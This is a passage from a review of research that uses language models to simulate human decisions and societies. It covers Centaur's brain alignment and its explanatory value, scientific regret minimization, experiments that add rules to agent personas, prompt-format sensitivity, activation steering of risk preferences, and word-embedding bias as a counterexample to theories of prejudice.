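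A second comparison used scans of five people reading short sentences. Training on human choices raised the correlation by 0.007 when the researchers pooled all layers, and made no significant difference in any single layer. They ran this test mainly to check that the training had not weakened the match that language models already show with the brain's language areas.

Orr and colleagues argue that the method mostly detects information about the task, which is bound to be present in both the brain and Centaur. Centaur's developers fitted separate weights for every person and brain region, so its internal values could predict brain activity without being organized like the brain. The correlation also doesn't show that Centaur uses those values to choose. To test that, researchers would have to change the values and see whether Centaur's choices change.

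Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show how easily brain alignment can arise. They asked language models to write down the activity of 14 brain regions at each decision, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers correlated with the real scans at 0.93. But the prompt contained an example of such a profile. If some regions are always more active than others during the task, a model can get a high correlation by repeating the example at every decision, without predicting any change between decisions. Centaur's analysis predicted how activity varied within each region, which is harder. Da Pelo and colleagues accept that their figure is not comparable with Centaur's, and their experiment is best read as a warning about correlations across regions.

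### Whether prediction amounts to explanation

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) accept that Psych-101 is valuable and that Centaur predicts well, but argue that Centaur does not advance psychological theory. They object that it has not been severely tested, meaning tested on the particular effects that psychologists use to tell theories apart, and that it lacks the most basic limits of the human mind.

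*Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (O'Grady, 2025), a news story in *Science*, reports that Bowers's team got Centaur to recall up to 256 digits, whereas people can usually recall about seven. The team could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond, which no person can do. A model can be wrong about unusual requests like these and still be right about ordinary choices. But the results matter for the claim of a shared mechanism, because psychologists explain much human behaviour by limits on memory and speed. If Centaur makes a humanlike mistake in a task that strains people's memory, that mistake cannot come from a strained memory.

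Bowers and colleagues say that even if a later version also had these limits, it would still be unclear what psychologists had learned. In the *Science* story, Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time but work differently.

Orr and colleagues also argue that Centaur's method rules out no result, so the model cannot even be wrong, which explains their paper's title. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. A researcher who found either effect would have to repair or give up the theory. But the same training on data from imaginary people whose memories worked in these ways would probably produce a model that predicts them equally well. If Centaur predicted badly, nobody could tell whether the fault lay in the data, the training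 or one of its 70 billion parameters. The argument is a sharper form of Roberts and Pashler's complaint about good fits.

The argument is sound as a description of the method, but it doesn't follow that the trained model is compatible with any result. Centaur makes definite predictions, and experiments like the card-sorting test can contradict them, though such experiments don't contradict any particular idea about the mind.

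Orr and colleagues also note that people and Centaur did not do the same experiments. Participants saw colours on a screen and pressed buttons, while Centaur was given sentences about colours and buttons. Nobody has given people the written versions to see whether they behave the same way. If they don't, Centaur could be predicting the results of a process that its own input doesn't trigger.

Binz has defended Centaur mainly by pointing to its uses, such as piloting experiments on it before running them with people. Namazova and colleagues' results count against that use, at least for tasks that depend on how behaviour unfolds over many trials. Centaur also has a use that requires only good predictions.

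### Using Centaur to improve a simpler model

Binz and colleagues applied Centaur to an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, had rated each product as good (1) or bad (0). The original study had compared three strategies, each of which multiplies the ratings by a set of weights and adds up the results.

| Strategy | 90% expert | 80% expert | 70% expert | 60% expert |
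|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the best | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Under "take the best", the most reliable expert who rates the products differently determines the choice, because each expert's weight is larger than the combined weights of all less reliable experts.

The researchers first gave the choices to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons step by step, and asked it to explain them. One suggestion was that people count the good ratings and turn to the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Written as a formula, this strategy fitted the choices better than all three original strategies. Its AIC, a measure of misfit that adds a penalty for every adjustable parameter, was 181.7. Centaur's was lower, at 72.5, so the formula was missing some predictable pattern in the choices.

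They then used a method called scientific regret minimization. When a formula fails to predict a choice, either the person chose randomly or the formula leaves something out. A more accurate model helps to separate the two. If the formula and Centaur both give a choice a probability of 12%, the choice was probably random. If the formula gives it 12% and Centaur gives it 80%, there is a pattern that the formula misses. Training the more accurate model normally requires a large dataset. This experiment had fewer than 100 participants, but Centaur was already trained.

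The researchers looked at the ten choices on which Centaur beat the formula by the most. In the cases they describe, the participant had chosen the product with fewer good ratings, but one that a more reliable expert favoured. People were evidently giving weight to the better experts even when there was no tie to break. So the researchers replaced the either-or rule with a blend:

score = σ × (take-the-best score) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

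Here σ is a number between 0 and 1, fitted to each participant. A second parameter, β, sets how reliably the participant picks the product with the higher score.

If the 90% and 60% experts rate product A as good, and everyone except the 90% expert rates product B as good, the tie-breaking rule counts two good ratings for A and three for B, so it favours B. With β at 2, the rule gives A a 12% probability of being chosen. With σ at 0.5, the blend scores A at 1.56 and B at 1.94, which raises that probability to 32%. The blend's AIC was 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, and its two adjustable parameters are easy to interpret.

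The explanation in this case is the formula, which specifies what information people use and how they combine it, so a psychologist can disagree with it and design an experiment to test it. Centaur showed how much there was to explain and where the earlier formula fell short. The researchers, not Centaur, came up with the idea of a blend when they saw the ten choices. Centaur doesn't need a human memory or a humanlike way of choosing for this purpose, as long as it predicts this experiment's choices better than the formula does.

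The explanation is still only a candidate. The researchers seem to have compared the formulas on the same participants whose choices had suggested the change, so a new group would provide a stronger test. They also conclude that people combine simple strategies instead of following a weighted sum, but the choices cannot establish that, because the blend is itself a weighted sum for every value of σ. With σ at 0.5, for example, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. A person who combined the two strategies would make the same choices as a person who used those weights. A record of which ratings people look at, and in what order, might distinguish the two processes.

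Centaur's reliance on earlier choices could also mislead researchers who use it in this way. If it predicts choices better than a formula because participants tend to press the same key twice, the choices it flags will reflect habit, and a researcher might change the account of how people weigh experts to fit a pattern unrelated to experts. Having Centaur predict each choice without the earlier ones, as its developers did in the two experiments on gambles and delayed rewards, would help prevent this.

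*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) later automated the procedure. Centaur finds the gaps in an interpretable model, and a reasoning model proposes revisions. In another test, on choices between options with several features, the resulting models predicted people's choices as well as the noise in the data allowed and remained interpretable.

Researchers could try the same approach on a social effect if they had a model that predicted people's votes accurately. They might start with the rule that each user upvotes a comment once enough others have, then look for votes that the model predicts but the rule misses. If those votes came mostly from users who had already replied to the comment, the researchers could add prior replies to the rule and test the revised rule in an experiment with new users.

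## Experiments that change one part of the simulation

A researcher can also test a rule inside a simulated society by giving every agent a new sentence or a longer feed, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the result with an unchanged run. If the outcome differs by more than chance would allow, the change caused the difference. A match with human data is weaker evidence of cause, because other mechanisms might have produced it.

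Changing one part of a simulation reveals a cause inside the simulation. If someone moves the mark for 3 on one of Craver's logarithmic sticks, products involving 3 come out wrong. This shows that the sticks multiply by the position of their marks, but not how people multiply. With LLM agents, even the cause inside the simulation can be hard to identify, because the researcher changes a text and the effect depends on how a model interprets it.

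### Adding one sentence to every agent

Liu and colleagues developed a method for such experiments, called RePair. It returns to the way researchers used Schelling's model, in which they wrote a rule, added it, and observed what the group did. They demonstrated its four steps on a simulated mid-twentieth-century American street with 32 homes, where 30% of the households were Black at the start. Each household was an LLM agent whose profile included its racial group. Every half-year for ten years, each agent chose an action such as talking to a neighbour or moving away, and the program filled vacated homes with one white and one Black household at a time.

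The first step is to calibrate the simulated world without any rule in it, so that the researchers cannot favour settings that make a particular rule look good. When households could choose as many actions as they liked, they mostly chatted and did chores, and decisions to move appeared in only one run out of six. When they had to pick one action, such decisions appeared in all six runs, so the researchers kept that setting. They also found in the logs that the program had failed to carry out some of the moves, and they fixed this before rerunning the affected comparisons. At this stage, the number of households leaving had to be able to rise or fall, but the street did not have to become segregated.

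Second, the researchers state a possible mechanism in one sentence and add it to every agent's profile. For prejudice, the sentence was "Your family would rather not live beside families unlike yourselves." They record in advance whether they expect the sentence to raise or lower the outcome, and they prepare several wordings with the same meaning.

The third step compares matched runs. Each pair uses the same model, profile text and description of the world, and differs only in whether the rule is present. Here the outcome Y was the percentage of white households leaving per half-year, minus the percentage of Black households leaving. For each pair, the researchers calculated

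d = s × (Y with the rule − Y without it),

where s is 1 for a rule that should widen the gap and −1 for one that should narrow it. The average of d is the rule's effect. Without any rule the gap was 2.4 percentage points. A rule under which families disliked being outnumbered widened it to 6.0, an effect of 3.6 points. The prejudice rule had a larger average effect, 4.3 points, but one that varied more between pairs.

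The last step is to read the traces, the logs of what every agent did. One rule, based on the theory that contact between groups improves their attitudes to each other, had no clear effect on the gap. In the traces, households with this rule directed only 34% of their actions towards neighbours, compared with 43% without it. The rule had not increased contact, so the result is weak evidence about what more contact would do.

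Liu and colleagues ran RePair in four simulated worlds.

| World | Outcome measured | Rules tested | Rules with a clear effect in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential segregation | Gap between white and Black departure rates | 8 | 5 |
| Public goods game with punishment | Share of decisions to contribute anything | 5 | 3 |
| Group discussion | Change in the group's average opinion | 5 | 1 |
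| Cooperation among changing partners | Average contribution | 5 | 3 |

An effect counts as clear here if its whole 90% interval, the range of plausible values for the effect, lay on the predicted side of zero. A rule that did nothing would pass this test about one time in 20, so roughly one of the 23 rules would have passed if none had any effect. Twelve passed, which is good evidence that a sentence in a profile can change what a group of agents does.

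This is weaker evidence that the agents followed the mechanism the sentence described. Under another of the segregation rules, every family preferred to live where most neighbours were of its own kind. At the start, the Black households lived among a majority of another group, so they would have left first if the agents had followed the rule literally. But over the ten years their departure rate hardly changed (3.8% with the rule, 3.4% without it), while the white rate rose from 5.8% to 8.7%.

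White households could become the minority later in a run as homes changed hands, which may explain part of the increase. The model may also have drawn on what it had learned about white flight, since the setting was mid-century America and the profiles named the races. A researcher could test this by replacing the races with invented groups and removing the date.

### Wordings that worked in opposite directions

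The public goods test was by far the largest. Four agents played a game with the same payoffs as Bin Tareaf's, and they could pay to take credits from one another. Liu and colleagues ran the baseline and each of five rules in 268 configurations. Each configuration combined one of four models with particular wordings of the rule, the profile and the world.

Without any rule, agents contributed in 84.8% of their decisions. A rule to take whatever option leaves the most credits lowered this by 78.6 percentage points, and a rule to give what one expects others to give raised it by 12.0. A rule about being willing to pay to make a point added 15.6 punishments per game to the usual 6.7. Agents with this rule contributed 2.7 percentage points less often but gave 1.45 credits more on average. In the human experiment that the simulation is based on, contributions stayed high when players could punish.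 Agents without a rule aimed 52% of their punishments at players who had given at least their table's average, which may be why punishment didn't sustain contributions in the simulation.

The rule for inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, had an average effect of only 0.4 points. It was tested in 26 wordings, such as "You do not like ending a period with less than the others got." Half of the wordings lowered contributions and half raised them, with effects ranging from 1.18 standard deviations below the baseline to 0.76 above it. Each estimate came from only 5 to 22 configurations, so chance accounts for some of this spread.

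The sentence could raise or lower contributions. Suppose one player gives 10 of their 20 credits and the other three give nothing. The pool returns 0.4 credits to each player for every credit given, so each receives 4, and the giver ends with 14 while the others have 24. A player who hates having less can give nothing next time, or spend credits to make the others lose more, which might frighten them into contributing. The sentence doesn't specify either response, so the outcome depends on how the model interprets it.

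A researcher who tried only one wording could have concluded that inequity aversion sustains cooperation, or that it destroys cooperation. The average of 0.4 would also mislead, because it would suggest that the rule makes no difference. The sentence's position mattered too. When Liu and colleagues moved the sentence from the end of the profile to just after the opening, the inequity rule's estimate fell by 10.9 points, and the rule about matching others kept only about a third of its effect.

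To see how many configurations such conclusions need, they drew samples of different sizes from their 268. Samples of eight were always enough to identify the strongest rule. But samples of 20 gave the same results as the full set on all five rules only 52% of the time, and samples of 40 did so 80% of the time. A simulation with one model and one set of prompts has only one configuration.

### A cascade that started too early

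The fourth world concerned a finding by Fowler and Christakis, who analysed public goods experiments in which people kept moving to new groups. People who had seen their groupmates give more then gave more in their next group. Generosity could therefore reach people who had never met the original giver, an effect called a cooperative cascade.

Liu and colleagues seated 16 agents at four tables for five periods, and no two agents met twice. After each period, a screen showed what everyone at the table had given. Under one rule, agents tended to do what the others around them had been doing, and average contributions rose by 1.76 credits from a baseline of 5.93, as they would if generosity were spreading.

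But the agents with this rule already gave more in the first period (7.3 credits against 5.7), before they had seen anyone's contribution, so they could not have been copying. That difference of 1.6 credits is nearly as large as the whole effect. Perhaps the model associates going along with others with being cooperative. Generosity may still have spread in later periods, but we can't tell from the average.

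The researchers say that testing this would need a separate change to the information agents receive. One way is to run the game with and without the rule, and with and without the screen. The part of the rule's effect that depends on seeing others is

(effect of the rule with the screen) − (effect of the rule without the screen).

If this is close to zero, the rule made the agents more generous and nothing spread between them.

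Groups of people often become more extreme when they talk, in whichever direction they already leaned. In the simulated discussions, a rule that made agents readier to state their real opinions raised the number of speaking turns from 2.5 to 6.2 per run, but the extra talking did not lead to polarization, and opinions stayed near the middle.

### Longer feeds and stated norms

In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) changed the agents' surroundings instead of their characters. They simulated a day on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to X, with 558 agents whose profiles and connections came from real users. The discussion started from 50 real posts about the AI company DeepSeek. Agents could read, like or repost a post, or quote it with a comment, and they could see how many likes and reposts each post already had.

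The researchers varied the number of posts an agent saw on each visit (7, 10, 18 or 33) and the information in the prompt about typical behaviour. In one version of the prompt, most responses were likes (about 80%), in another most were reposts (about 90%), and a third had no such figures.

Agents responded to a smaller share of posts when they saw more of them. Compared with a feed of seven posts, the odds that an agent did more than read a post were 0.65 times as high with 10 posts, 0.47 with 18 and 0.27 with 33. Peng and colleagues consider this consistent with theories of limited attention. But an agent that liked exactly one post per visit would produce similar figures, because it would like one post in seven on the shortest feed and one in 33 on the longest. Its odds of liking a post on the longest feed would be about 0.19 times those on the shortest. Limited attention could make a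 person behave this way, but so could any habit of picking about one post at a time. Counting responses per visit would help to show whether the longer feed changed anything else.

The stated norms had a strong effect on the kind of response. These are the estimated shares for the shortest feed, among agents that responded at all:

| Norm in the prompt | Likes | Reposts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | under 2% |
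| Mostly likes | 92.7% | under 1% |
| Mostly reposts | 29.3% | 61.7% |

Peng and colleagues argue that agents simply obeying an instruction would respond to it equally in every condition. But the share of reposts under the repost norm rose from 61.7% with seven posts to 82.6% with 33, so they infer that the agents used the norm as information about their surroundings. This variation rules out rigid obedience, but the agents could still have been obeying more loosely, since a model may follow the same instruction more or less closely when the rest of the prompt gets longer.

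Popularity had the strongest association with responding, which the researchers describe as consistent with a bandwagon effect. But this part was not an experiment, because likes accumulated as the agents acted. All 558 agents also ran on the same model. If that model tends to prefer certain posts, those posts will collect likes early and keep collecting them, even if no agent responds to the count. Giving extra likes to randomly chosen posts at the start would separate the two explanations.

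### Why a prompt without a norm is not a blank control

In the Weibo experiment, agents with no stated norm already preferred liking and hardly ever reposted. Peng and colleagues conclude that the version without a norm is not neutral, because it still contains a task, a list of possible actions and a persona, and the model has its own tendencies in responding to them. They suggest that some of these tendencies may have nothing to do with Weibo. For example, quoting requires more text than reposting, and language models may tend to produce longer output.

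The "mostly likes" norm raised the share of likes by 18 points and the "mostly reposts" norm raised the share of reposts by about 60. This doesn't show that the second norm is three times as powerful, because the first matched what the agents were already doing and had little room to change it. If real users repost by default, a message about liking could change their behaviour a great deal while barely affecting the agents.

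People in an experiment also have habits and assumptions, but random assignment gives the treatment and control groups the same mixture of them on average, and the treatment cannot change the ones people had before the experiment. An LLM agent has no past until the model supplies one, and the model may supply a different past for each treatment.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, set the price of each of 40 grocery products at 11 levels, from zero to twice the normal price. GPT-4o mini played a customer and filled in details that the prompt had left blank. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for the competing product, although changing today's price cannot change what the customer paid last time.

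Suppose that people who paid $3 last time buy at $3 in 70% of cases and at $4 in 40%, so the true effect of the increase is a fall of 30 points. If the model assumes that a customer who sees $4 also paid $4 last time, the price looks normal, and the simulated customer might buy in 65% of cases. The effect then appears to be only 5 points. Written out, with x standing for everything the prompt leaves out, the experimenter wants

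Σₓ P(buy | price, x) × P(x),

but the prompt yields

Σₓ P(buy | price, x) × P(x | price).

The two are equal only if the unstated details don't depend on the price.

In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, purchases fell steadily as prices rose, but the simulated customers bought most at mid-range prices and less when the product was cheaper or more expensive. Adding demographic details to the prompt reduced the mismatch but didn't remove it. Specifying everything else creates another problem, because a simulated customer whose prompt lists competitors' prices will give them more attention than most shoppers do. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which applies psychologists' standards of validity to LLM research, describes the same difficulty for causal claims in general.

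Gui and Toubia recommend revealing the experiment's design in the prompt, so that the model does not infer anything from a particular price. This improved the results with every model they tested, but it conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' requirement that agents should not be able to work out what an experiment is testing. A researcher could try to reveal only that a value was set at random, without naming the theory, but if the experiment is famous, even that may lead the model to recall it.

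### The same persona in a different format

Changes to a prompt that are not meant to matter can still affect how agents behave. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both had the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximize long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written as a short paragraph and 23.0% of the time when it was written as a bulleted list.

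The two texts differed in more than the bullets. The list had a separate line, "Stay strategic and competitive", while the paragraph mentioned competitiveness only at the end of a sentence. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from emphasis, and a list with exactly the same words as the paragraph would better isolate the effect of format. Still, a researcher would probably have treated the two texts as interchangeable.

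The size of the effect depended on the model. The largest difference between any two of the three formats (the third was a table) was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk changed cooperation by up to 19.3 points in GPT-5.2, and changing how the prompt displayed past rounds changed it by at most 6.2 points.

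Playing against another agent made GPT-5.2 more sensitive to the format. Ye and colleagues also had it play against four simple programs: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, one that chose at random and one that copied the agent's last move. Changing the paragraph to a list altered cooperation by 27 points on average against these programs, compared with 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. This is probably because only the last of these programs retaliates when the agent defects. When both players respond to each other, a few extra defections can provoke more. DeepSeek agents, by contrast, were less sensitive to the format when they played each other.

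In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied to one another for 15 rounds. After the personas changed from lists to prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched cases, but responded to the same agent in only 55.1% of cases. With prose, they contacted agents with other opinions more often, and the network that formed was less divided by opinion. A study that recorded only how often agents posted or replied would have missed these differences.

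It is hard to know in advance which details to check. An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), found that a longer feed made the GPT-5.2 echo chamber stronger, while the chance of an agent being active in a round made no significant difference. In the later paper, the chance of being active made a significant difference and feed length did not. The researchers propose stating a claim, listing the details that should not affect it, varying them, and limiting the claim to the conditions in which it held. A claim about why something happens needs more of these checks than a suggestion for further study does.

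The earlier paper considers the objection that, because LLM agents are not human, no amount of checking can make their behaviour evidence about people. Its answer is that claims which survive such checks across several models deserve more weight than claims which don't. This is a reasonable way to rule out results that depend on a particular prompt, but it gives less support to claims about people, because models trained on similar text can share the same fault. For example, the models in Bin Tareaf's public goods game all failed to match the human figure for the last round. Ye and colleagues accept that agreement with human behaviour needs separate testing.

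### Changing the model's activations

Rewording a prompt changes many things inside a model at once. Researchers can make more specific changes if they have access to the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in the activations that correspond to traits such as willingness to take risks, then altered those patterns while the model was making a choice.

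Their main example was a lottery. An agent running on Llama 3.3 70B chose between 50 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of n tokens. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would switch to the gamble when n passed 100. The agents switched at about 125, so they were somewhat risk-averse, as people tend to be.

To find the pattern, the researchers ran the lottery with many values of n, recorded the activations at the model's 48th layer, and labelled each trial by whether the agent had gambled. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the label from the activations h:

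score = w · h + b.

The weights w define a direction. With only two activations, suppose that safe choices cluster around (1, 2) and risky ones around (3, 2). The direction from safe to risky is then (1, 0), and adding twice that direction to (1, 2) gives (3, 2). The same operation works on a list of thousands of numbers:

h′ = h + λŵ,

where ŵ is the direction scaled to length 1 and λ is how far to push. A positive λ made the agent gamble earlier, and a negative one made it more cautious. By adjusting λ, Fan and colleagues could place the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2.

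They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a combination of 65,536 features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Another language model had labelled each feature from the texts that activate it. The researchers increased two features related to risk and converted the result back into activations, which lowered the switching point to between 65 and 75 tokens, depending on the size of the increase. Prompts gave much cruder control. An agent described as "barely" risk-taking behaved as usual, while one described as "slightly" risk-taking gambled for prizes of only 20 to 25 tokens.

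Steering was not always better than prompting. In the ultimatum game, worked examples in the prompt moved the lowest offer an agent would accept from roughly 10 to 40 tokens. When agents had to think of uses for a brick, turning up features for creativity slightly lowered the ratings, while a prompt to reason step by step raised them by 1.52 points on a ten-point scale.

These experiments give evidence that the model uses a particular pattern when it chooses, which the comparison of Centaur's activations with brain scans could not. It is less certain what the pattern represents. Since the agents gambled when the prize was large, most trials labelled "risky" must also have had large prizes. The pattern could therefore represent the size of the prize, and steering with it might make the agent treat 60 tokens like 130. A choice between two guaranteed amounts would help to separate risk from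 prize size. If a steered agent preferred a guaranteed 40 tokens to a guaranteed 50, the pattern would not represent risk.

The label for the other game raises a similar doubt. Fan and colleagues counted accepting an offer as high altruism, but a purely selfish player would also accept 10 tokens, because rejecting them leaves the player with nothing. A direction found this way could as easily represent greed. The altruism label is a gloss in Egan's sense, and it needs support from other tasks.

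Fan and colleagues warn that pushing a feature too far produces nonsense and that turning up one feature may activate others, so even with steering the researcher may change more than one thing. They studied only single agents. In a simulated group, steering might help with the lack of variety seen in earlier experiments, because each agent could have its own λ and so its own attitude to risk. A researcher could then change how widely the attitudes vary and see how this affects the group.

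### From causes in the simulation to causes in people

Concluding that any of these causes also operates in people requires the further assumption that the same change would affect people in the same way. This holds only if what the researcher changed corresponds to something that can vary among people, if people respond to it as the agents do, through the same intermediate steps, and if nothing the simulation leaves out cancels the response. An experiment on the simulation cannot test these conditions, however many configurations it includes.

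Changing one part of a simulation can affect agents differently from people. Reshuffling the connections between players lowered cooperation among people, but on one network it raised cooperation among the agents that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested. The option to punish usually raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in several of the models Bin Tareaf tested. Both changes affected the agents, but a policy based on either result would have gone wrong.

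The best support comes from making the same change in an experiment with people. This would be fairly simple for some of the causes in this section.

| Cause in the simulation | Human data that would test it |
|---|---|
| A longer feed leads agents to respond to fewer of the posts | Give users feeds of random length and count responses per post and per visit |
| A stated norm changes the kind of response | Show random users different figures for how others respond, after measuring what they do without any |
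| Copying others raises contributions | Have groups play with and without seeing past contributions, and compare them from the first period on |
| A taste for risk changes what a group does | Measure each person's switching point in a lottery, then form groups with different mixtures |

Matching the average effect would not be enough, since populations A and B in the conformity example showed the same average effect but followed different rules. The researcher also needs several choices from each participant, a record of what the participant had seen before each choice, and data on the intermediate steps. In the contribution game, the researcher would have to show that people gave more after seeing generous groupmates, not merely that they gave more.

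Segregation is a harder case because researchers cannot assign prejudice to families at random. In census data, white population growth dropped sharply in neighbourhoods whose minority share was just above a certain level, which differed between cities. All four rules that widened the gap on the simulated street might fit that pattern. Comparing when families left may be more useful, because the traces show that timing differed between the rules. When families expected neighbours like themselves to leave, the average departure came in the 7th half-year, compared with the 11th without any rule. Attachment to the house and street delayed it to the 13th or 14th.

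If expectations work this way in people, families who expect their neighbours to go should leave earlier than similar families in the same street who don't. Researchers could test this by asking residents about their expectations, attitudes to other groups and attachment to the area, then recording who moves and when. They would have to ask before the departures begin, because families may revise their reasons after they move.

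## What a simulation can show without sharing the human mechanism

Some conclusions hold even if simulated agents work quite differently from people. Suppose a theorist says that a convention can form only among individuals who know they belong to a group. The prompt in Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game described a game between two players, yet whole groups of agents settled on one letter. This counts against the theory even if the agents had learned how to play such games from published research.

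### Showing that a feature is not necessary

The theorist's claim fails because a feature is not necessary for an effect if a system without that feature produces the effect. One good counterexample is enough, even if it doesn't closely match human data. Schelling's model shows that segregation can arise without anyone wanting it, but it leaves open why real families moved.

A well-known argument of this kind concerns language and prejudice, and it is older than today's LLMs. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used GloVe, a program that turns each word into a list of 300 numbers according to the words that appear near it in web text. Words that keep similar company get similar lists. The researchers measured whether a word w was closer to pleasant or to unpleasant words:

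association(w) = average cos(w, pleasant words) − average cos(w, unpleasant words)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, using invented figures, if "rose" has an average cosine of 0.40 with the pleasant words and 0.25 with the unpleasant ones, its association is 0.15. If "wasp" has 0.20 and 0.35, its association is −0.15.

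Psychologists measure associations between concepts with the Implicit Association Test. Participants sort words faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key than when insects and pleasant words do. GloVe word vectors showed the same kinds of association as people for flowers and insects, and for race and gender.

GloVe shows that a learner can acquire these associations without meeting people, belonging to a group or gaining anything from looking down on another. Caliskan and colleagues raise the possibility that mere exposure to everyday language accounts for the same biases in people. Narayanan goes further in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. He treats transmission through language as a null hypothesis that researchers should rule out before turning to more complicated accounts of prejudice.

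LLMs show similar associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a test by Bai and colleagues in which a model attaches either a man's or a woman's name to each word in a list. If the words concern careers and family, the score is

(share of career words given men's names) + (share of family words given women's names) − 1.

Random pairing scores about 0 and complete stereotyping scores 1. A model that gives men's names to 80% of the career words and women's names to 90% of the family words scores 0.7. Bai and colleagues found that LLMs that showed little bias in explicit tests still paired words in stereotyped ways. The 2026 experiments found that this bias sometimes shrinks when a model reasons before answering.

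GloVe is a better counterexample than an LLM, although LLMs behave more like people. Its whole procedure is public, so we can be sure what it lacks. An LLM was probably trained on text about the Implicit Association Test, and its developers have tuned it to avoid open prejudice. That tuning may have covered direct questions but not word pairings, which could produce a gap between the two that resembles a person hiding a prejudice.

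### What the training text carries

The main objection is that people wrote GloVe's training text. Many of them had the loyalties, fears and interests that GloVe lacks, and GloVe may only be reproducing the resulting biases. Similarly, a machine with no sense of humour can play a recording of a conversation that contains jokes, but this doesn't show that people can invent jokes without a sense of humour. Caliskan and colleagues themselves say that language contains "imprints" of historic biases.

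This objection rules out conclusions about how an effect first arose. GloVe cannot show that prejudice would have appeared in a population where nobody had ever felt loyal to a group. Similarly, LLM agents that herd cannot show that people would herd if nobody had ever feared standing out, since that fear may have shaped the text the agents learned from.

The objection does not affect conclusions about how an effect is passed on. Someone may avoid a food because their family always has, without ever having had the illness that first put an ancestor off it. Similarly, a learner can pick up a group association from language that already contains it. This counts against a theory that every prejudiced person must have had hostile motives or bad experiences of their own, but not against a theory that such motives were needed somewhere in the history.

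| Conclusion | Does it survive the objection? |
|---|---|
| A learner can acquire a group bias without group loyalty of its own | Yes, if the text already carries the bias |
| A group bias can arise where nobody has ever had group loyalty | No |
| A group can strongly favour one word although its members start with only a slight preference | Yes, because the interaction strengthens the preference |
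| People acquire their biases from language | Undecided without human data |

The third conclusion comes from Flint and colleagues' naming games, in which the favoured word won more often as groups grew. The agents' probabilities may well carry traces of human writing, but those traces did not increase with group size.

Rule-based models are better suited than LLMs for studying the origins of a feature such as group loyalty, because the researcher writes every rule and can check that none of them contains that feature. With an LLM, the researcher would have to remove traces of the feature from the training text, which may be impossible for something so widespread.

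The last conclusion in the table is also uncertain because people encounter far fewer words than the program did. The version of GloVe that Caliskan and colleagues used was trained on about 840 billion words of web text. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 146 million, nearly 6,000 times fewer, and may not be able to learn the same associations from them. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* partly answers this objection by reporting many of the same biases in children's books, television shows and speech to children. People therefore encounter the information early, though they may not absorb it.

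*Word Embeddings and Human Cognition* treats the effect of language statistics on learners as a psychological hypothesis, and researchers have begun to test it. *Are You What You Read?*, a preregistered study, measured the implicit attitudes to immigration of readers of two British newspapers. The *Daily Mail* tended to use more negative words near words for immigrants, and the *Guardian* more positive ones. *Daily Mail* readers also showed more negative associations than *Guardian* readers.

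The language hypothesis predicts this, but people choose their newspapers, and those who already dislike immigration may prefer the *Daily Mail*. Assigning people at random to read one paper for several months would separate the two explanations. GloVe made such an experiment worth running by showing that text alone contains enough information to produce the association in some learner.

### A predicted benefit from discussion

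Researchers can also use a simulation to look for new effects. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), Cross, Haber and Yamins first made GPT-4o agents reproduce known experiments and then changed the conditions to see what would happen.

One of the experiments, by Feinberg and colleagues, was a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 10 points a round, and the group fund doubled the players' contributions and shared them equally. Partners changed every round. In one condition, players could send a note about a groupmate to that person's next partners. In another, they could also vote to exclude someone from a round. Human players contributed more when they could gossip, and most when they could also exclude people.

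Cross and colleagues started with simple agents and added components only when those agents failed. Agents with distinct personas and a prompt to think about other players' intentions reproduced three of the six human patterns the researchers had listed. A further prompt to think strategically about long-term earnings raised this to five. The agents still missed the sixth pattern, since their contributions stayed flat with gossip alone, whereas people's fell.

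When agents could talk before each round, in addition to gossip and exclusion, average contributions rose from 35.76 to 38.17. The difference was particularly clear in the first round, when players had no other way to coordinate.

Cross and colleagues describe the added components as necessary for reproducing the human results. This is true of their GPT-4o agents, but it may not be true of people. A simulation can show that a feature is not necessary in general by reproducing an effect without it, but a simulation that fails without the feature does not show that people need it. Human players may become less generous out of irritation with free-riders, without any strategic reflection. A prompt for emotional reflection did not reproduce the decline in GPT-4o agents, but that may only show how GPT-4o plays an emotional person.

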